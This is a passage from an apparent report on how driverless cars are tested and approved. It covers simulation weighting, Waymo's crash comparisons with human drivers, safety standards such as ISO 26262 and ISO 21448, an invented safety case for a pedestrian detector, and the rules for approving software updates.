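A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will often stop during a lucky run. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit that avoids this problem. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, the true chance of a new kind of failure stays below the limit throughout the series of tests, so a developer can check as often as it likes. They tried the method on records of AI coding agents, not of vehicles.

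The result also depends on what counts as a new kind. Treating a closed lane by day and a closed lane at night as different kinds will produce more one-off events than treating them as one. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if none of the existing fixes would have dealt with it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the calculation to situations that a system has encountered, but too few times to handle reliably.

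Neither method measures how serious the next surprise will be. Both also require the test conditions to match the conditions of later use, or a correction for the difference, so a driving log from Phoenix is weak evidence about surprises in a city with snow.

### Testing faster in simulation

Simulation can test a car in rare events without billions of miles of driving. In one approach, a program searches for failures by varying details such as another car's speed or the moment a pedestrian steps out, repeatedly adjusting the scene to bring the tested car closer to a crash. This finds faults quickly, but it does not show how often such crashes would occur on the road.

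To estimate a rate, testers can make rare events common in the simulator and then correct for it. They multiply each simulated crash by a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real traffic / its probability in the simulator

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of all crashes / number of simulated drives

In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously on one real drive in 10,000. The simulator makes this happen on half of its drives, so each crash after a cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 simulated drives, the tested car faces about 500 cut-ins and crashes in 50 of them. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash in 100,000 real drives. Without the extra cut-ins, testers would need about 5 million simulated drives to see 50 crashes.

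This works well only if testers know which situations are dangerous. The ordinary drives in the example have a weight of about 2, because the simulator includes them half as often as they really occur. A crash on one of these drives would add 2 / 1,000 to the estimate, 200 times as much as all the cut-in crashes together. One unexpected crash can therefore make the estimate unreliable.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used neural networks to decide when the surrounding traffic should do something dangerous. Almost every moment of normal driving is uneventful, so a network trained on all of it learns very little about crashes. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and connected the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, gives the example of keeping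 moments when another driver runs a red light. In the simulation, other drivers behave normally most of the time but act dangerously at critical moments, and the researchers weight the results to correct for the added danger.

Feng and colleagues tested an automated car in simulated traffic on two real tracks, one highway and one urban. Their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If a speed-up of 1,000 applied to the figure of 275 million miles for road deaths, it would fall to 275,000 miles.

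They also describe the method as unbiased, meaning the weighted estimate agrees on average with the result of a much longer test in ordinary simulated traffic. Simulated traffic may still differ from real traffic. If the simulator has no pickup hanging at an angle behind a tow truck, no weight can correct for its absence. The other vehicles on the test tracks were virtual, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how well a car's cameras would detect real ones.

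A simulator contains only what its makers put into it, directly or through recorded data, so a billion simulated miles may include fewer kinds of unexpected events than a million real ones. Koopman wrote in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". This is slightly too strong for simulators that use recorded traffic, since a recording can contain things that no engineer thought of.

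### Waymo's crash record

The largest published test of a driverless system is Waymo's service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of street.

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles travelled in the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have higher crash rates. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32 per cent that people do not report to the police. Waymo's own crashes count regardless of fault.

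Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The counts in the table are calculated from these figures, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
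| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Chance therefore does not plausibly explain the difference. The reduction varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury-causing crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less common than for human drivers, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86 per cent less common.

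An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, found similar results. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68 per cent figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

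The institute found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different outcomes over different periods and Waymo's weighting raises the human crash rate for dense streets. But they show how much a city's result can depend on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used.

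### The dispute over the record

There is a strong case for judging a car by its crashes, because crashes are the harm that people want to prevent and the count includes every cause, predicted or not. It makes no difference to someone hit by a car whether a person or software made the mistake. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, delaying driverless cars like its own until nobody can find a fault in them would lead to more injuries.

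Critics question the comparison with an average driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect on present traffic, which includes those drivers. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

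The reply is convincing about old cars. Waymo estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes, so braking alone would prevent roughly one crash in eight. The reply is weaker on distracted and drunk drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, and without that figure Waymo's crash rate can't be compared directly with theirs.

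An average can also hide an increase in risk for some people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a car should not reduce total harm by transferring risk from one group to another. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists show no such transfer between these groups, but the groups are too broad to show whether road workers or children near school buses face a higher risk.

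The roads in the comparison are a more serious limitation. The cars drive only on streets that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. None of the cities has much snow. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

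Waymo also acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. At the 2013 US average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, we could not quite be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. The data include deaths in the category "serious injury or worse", but three crashes are too few to show whether the few severe crashes that remain are more often fatal.

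Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in place of road data on deaths. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but they cannot reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

Finally, crash counts omit dangerous behaviour that causes no harm. If a car illegally passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, those miles are recorded as safe. As Koopman put it in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." Suppose one in every 1,000 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injures a child. A fleet that made 100 such passes would have about a 90 per cent chance of injuring nobody, in which case its crash rate would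 not reflect the danger.

Waymo can reply that 271 million miles would have produced more injuries if dangerous behaviour were common. That is a fair argument about total risk, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place. Raw incident counts are no better a measure, because they can include very minor contact. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes in six months under the federal reporting rules, which at first counted any physical contact. Waymo calculates that, excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph.

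A fair comparison of violations would need the number of stopped buses and closed lanes that driverless cars encountered, how often they broke the rules there, and the same figures for human drivers. People break these rules too, as the drivers who passed the bus in Austin did. But Waymo's safety comparison doesn't include these figures, and the police records it uses for human drivers cover only drivers who crashed.

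## Standards, safety cases and approval of changing software

Most of the miles that could reveal a driverless car's rare failures come after its release, so the decision to release it must depend partly on how engineers designed and tested it. Several standards describe how to do this design and testing. Developers usually present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

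### When nothing is broken

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a bug in the code. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Ratings run from A to D, and D requires the strictest development and testing. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* points out that the standard does not cover the intended function itself. A network that mistakes the moon for a yellow light has run as its engineers built it, so the mistake is not a malfunction under the standard.

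The standard's methods are also poorly suited to neural networks. Reviewers inspect source code, but a network's behaviour comes from its weights. Testers measure how much of the code their tests run, but Pei and colleagues showed that this measure means little for a network.

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, discussed these problems in six workshops with engineers from Swedish companies, including Volvo's car and lorry makers. They concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. The workshops left some basic questions open:

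- Is a network a single software unit or a larger component?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a network?
- Which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements?
- Can a wrong answer count as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets numerical targets?

Treating a network's wrong answers as hardware failures would give engineers a numerical target, but one that is impractical to test and based on a poor comparison. The strictest rating requires less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A detector that examines ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if every error were dangerous, it would have to make less than one error in 3.6 trillion images. Most errors in single images do no harm, but no practical test could confirm a target anywhere near this strict. Hardware parts also wear out at random, so two copies seldom fail together, while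 two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image.

In 2017, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners from the car industry, aerospace and other safety-critical fields. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found learned features particularly difficult to verify, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The sample was small and informally recruited, and companies have gained much experience since. But the mismatch with ISO 26262 follows from the methods the standard requires, so it does not depend on the survey.

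### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without any malfunction. The cause may be a poor specification, such as Uber's software having no goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, or poor performance, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light. The standard divides the situations a car can encounter into four groups.

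| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers confirm that the car copes | Engineers improve the car or restrict its use |
| Unknown | The car copes, although nobody has checked | Engineers search for these situations and estimate the remaining risk |

The aim is to make both hazardous groups small enough to accept. In an invented example, a carmaker takes the low yellow moon through the process:

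1. Analysts describe the function, which is to slow down for yellow lights, and a hazard, which is braking for no reason and being hit from behind. They decide how often this may happen.
2. They look for weaknesses in perception and for circumstances that could expose them. Someone suggests round yellow objects above the road, including the moon, which makes this triggering condition known.
3. Testers show the network night scenes with a low moon. It reports a traffic light in some of them, so the scenario is hazardous.
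4. Engineers change the software. The moon looks about as wide as a 30-centimetre lamp 34 metres away. At 14 metres per second, the lamp would look 1.7 times as wide after one second, while the moon would look the same. The software can therefore reject a "light" that does not grow as the car approaches.
5. Testers repeat the moon scenes and check that the car still recognises real lights. They find that the new rule rejects every light while the car is standing still, so the engineers limit it to a moving car.
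6. The team uses road tests and simulation to look for triggering conditions that nobody listed. It estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to release the system.
7. After release, the company watches for unexplained braking and takes any new cause back to step 2.

If nobody thinks of the moon in step 2, it can be found only in the last two steps. In Jordan Nelson's case, a customer reported the problem. The standard has a category for unknown hazards, but it cannot give engineers a way to count them. ISO (2026) began a working-draft study for a second edition in July 2026.

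Three newer documents deal more directly with automated vehicles and networks. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case. Developers must support every claim with reasoning and evidence, respond to long lists of possible hazards, and choose indicators that would show, once the car is in service, that a claim was wrong. The standard does not set a minimum level of driving performance.

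ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the development of AI components, including their safety requirements, training data and monitoring after release. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. Neither document specifies how many pedestrians a detector may miss, and neither is a full international standard yet.

### Training data as the specification

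A US National Academies committee examined learned components in cars, medical devices and other safety-critical systems. Its report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), contrasts the best image classifier's accuracy of 97 per cent with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, because accuracy in classifying photographs is not a failure rate for a car. But the gap is so wide that the committee reasonably concluded that better networks alone won't close it, and that the rest of the system has to compensate for their errors.

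For a learned component, training examples take the place of the written specification that engineers would give an ordinary one, so the National Academies propose writing requirements for the data. Engineers would first list the scenarios in which the car will operate, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. For each, they would set an accuracy target and estimate how much data the network needs to reach it. During training, they could give more weight to scenarios in which errors do the most harm.

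A separate team would collect the test data, so a situation would be missed only if both teams overlooked it. Testers would also change image backgrounds to detect shortcuts like that of Pomerleau's network, which steered by the grass.

The report presents findings and a research agenda instead of numbered recommendations. The agenda includes better ways to specify data, detect shortcuts, measure a network's uncertainty and explain its answers. Some of the methods a strong safety case would need are therefore still research problems. Other proposals, which need no new science, are that an independent body should analyse incidents, including near misses, and that companies should have to remove the known causes from systems already in use. The National Academies state that they are not urging the public to trust such systems broadly.

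### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

In this invented case, a company claims that its car will fail to detect a pedestrian in time in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters on city streets with a 30-mph limit. The detector misses a pedestrian if it has not reported the person by the time the car is 20 metres away, roughly its stopping distance.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | The test encounters represent the streets where the car will drive | No misses in 3,000 encounters recorded by a separate team |
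| The lidar detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 | The same | No misses in 300 encounters |
| Both miss the same person in fewer than 1 encounter in 100,000 | The sensors work differently, so their errors are unrelated | The two limits multiplied together, and an analysis that found no common cause |

The first two limits each hold with 95 per cent confidence, calculated with the formula used for miles driven without a death. The third depends on the argument that the errors are unrelated, which an unknown condition could invalidate.

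Suppose people sometimes cross the road carrying a large sheet of plasterboard upright, which hides most of the body. The camera network does not recognise a person, and the lidar detector measures a flat panel. The software classifies the panel as a fixed hoarding and predicts that it will stay at the kerb. If this happens in one encounter in 10,000, the detectors both miss a person at least ten times as often as the company claims. At that rate, there is a 74 per cent chance that the 3,000 test encounters included no such person. The company's conclusion can therefore be false even if every figure in the evidence column is correct.

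To test the combined claim directly, the company would need about 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. A good reviewer would instead ask what could hide a person from both sensors, and might think of large objects. The company should also count how often its cars notice a person too late. In the first 100,000 encounters after release, it would expect about ten late detections, but its safety case allows only one.

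### Accidents and attacks

People can also make a network fail on purpose. Carmakers analyse accidents under ISO 26262 and attacks under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the two procedures for perception networks. It covers five weaknesses: failure on unfamiliar scenes, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explanations, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For each weakness, it examines what accident could result and how an attacker could exploit it.

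A slow network may detect an obstacle too late for the car to brake, and an attacker could try to slow the network further with flickering lights. A sticker on a vehicle might make a network detect no objects on an occupied road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the risk of the sticker attack as high because it could cause a crash and the attacker only needs to get near the vehicle.

Combining the analyses makes sense because one weakness can produce both kinds of harm. But the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Attacks that work in the laboratory often fail on commercial sign readers, so the ease of an attack has to be tested on the actual car. The accident rating for implausible outputs also assumes that a driver may regain control, which is impossible in an empty robotaxi.

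### What each safeguard would catch

*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, calling safety filters and guardrails "the most immediate challenge." Six technical safeguards are common or widely proposed.

| Safeguard | Failure it would catch | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Glare hides a pedestrian from the camera | The car detects deep water and drives in |
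| Rule-based limits around a learned planner | The planned path crosses a red light | Perception never reports the red light |
| Runtime monitor | An object looks unlike anything in the training data | An ordinary-looking scene contains a pedestrian the network has missed |
| Narrower operating conditions | Cars enter closed freeway lanes | A towed pickup hangs into a permitted street |
| Staged release | An update causes frequent errors | An update causes rare or seasonal errors |
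| Retesting old behaviour | An update breaks something the tests cover | Two features interact in a way no test includes |

In theory, using several independent sensors can greatly reduce errors. If each of six sensor systems were wrong 3 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all six would be wrong at once less than one time in a billion. But if one scene in 100,000 causes them all to fail, the combined error rate cannot fall below that, however many sensors engineers add. Additional sensors also do not help when a car detects a hazard but chooses the wrong response, as in several of the robotaxi recalls.

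Rules around a learned planner are easier to check than the planner, but most of them rely on the same list of objects it does. A simple lidar check for anything solid in the car's path depends less on that list, because it does not need to know what the object is. Participants in the Swedish workshops discussed a more ambitious design, a "safety cage" that would hand control to software without learned parts whenever the input looked unfamiliar. That software would still have to find a safe place to stop, which is hard on a freeway. Rules can also be wrong, like the one that delayed braking in Uber's car.

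Runtime monitors share some of the weaknesses of the networks they check, as Tesla's poor-visibility warnings showed. The National Academies also note that a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar objects can miss them, because it usually relies on features that the network learned for its original task. If the vehicles in the training data varied in colour and size but were all upright, the network may not represent orientation, and the monitor may not flag an overturned lorry as unfamiliar. Engineers cannot confirm before release that the training data varied in all the ways that will matter.

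Operating limits work best when the car can check them without a neural network. It can use a map to stay off freeways and a clock to stay off the road at night. To obey a limit such as "no fog", it may depend on a neural network that sometimes fails to recognise fog in camera images. Restrictions such as a freeway ban also prevent many trips on which nothing would have gone wrong.

In a staged release, a company gives an update to part of its fleet first. If 100 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover 105,000 miles in a week. An error that the update causes once every 100,000 miles on average has a 65 per cent chance of appearing in that week, while one that occurs once every 10 million miles has about a 1 per cent chance. A trial during the school holidays also gives little evidence of how the updated cars respond to school buses.

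Retesting a complete car might have exposed the conflict that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, if the test had kept the car waiting behind a bus for long enough. Retesting is therefore most useful when it covers the whole car's behaviour, including responses the engineers did not mean to change.

### Who approves an update

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act later if it finds a defect. No federal standard requires automated systems to pass a driving test. A company can therefore install a new driving network across its fleet without federal approval, and must file a recall report only if it identifies a safety defect or a breach of a standard. States can impose further limits through permits, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

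According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, the agency is adapting the older rules, many of which assume a human driver, and has studied how 81 of them apply to unusual designs and automated vehicles. It is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulation, the proposed topics include safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, and comments are due by July 2027. Because the guidance is voluntary, companies would still decide whether to install an update.

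Under the European Union's type approval system, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU has had specific rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's approvals, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

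Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States takes part only in the parallel regulation. It is expected to start the process of adopting that text, but can decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

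Both UN texts rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach suits systems whose failures nobody can list in advance, but authorities must be able to find the weaknesses in a safety case. Sidley notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits and more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out in September that Regulation 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

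In type-approval countries, UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. A manufacturer must record which software its vehicles run and assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement before installing the update. A retrained perception network would probably need approval, while new music software would not.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that, for networks, authorities should check how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and should not have to approve each new version of a model. This could work for companies that update often, but only if their records are reliable. The Victorian traffic-camera audit showed that an organisation can lose track of which version it is using. Also in October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider special requirements for end-to-end models, whose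 errors are hard to reproduce and trace.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate authorisation for cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. Its safety principles must aim for these cars to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. A named company remains responsible for how an authorised car drives, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves detailed rules on updates to later regulations, but the company remains responsible after an update. The Act makes it a crime to withhold or misstate certain safety information, which would matter in a case like Cruise's.

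US rules allowed Waymo to install its August 2025 update without a federal check, and the recall followed in December. Under type approval, an authority would probably have reviewed a change to prediction first, but it would have found the problem only if the safety case or a test had connected prediction with the older feature for clearing the way. Prior approval could also have delayed the repair, which Waymo installed in less than two weeks. Authorities could limit the risk during such a delay by letting companies install urgent restrictions at once, such as a ban on driving on certain roads, while still reviewing changes to the driving software before release.
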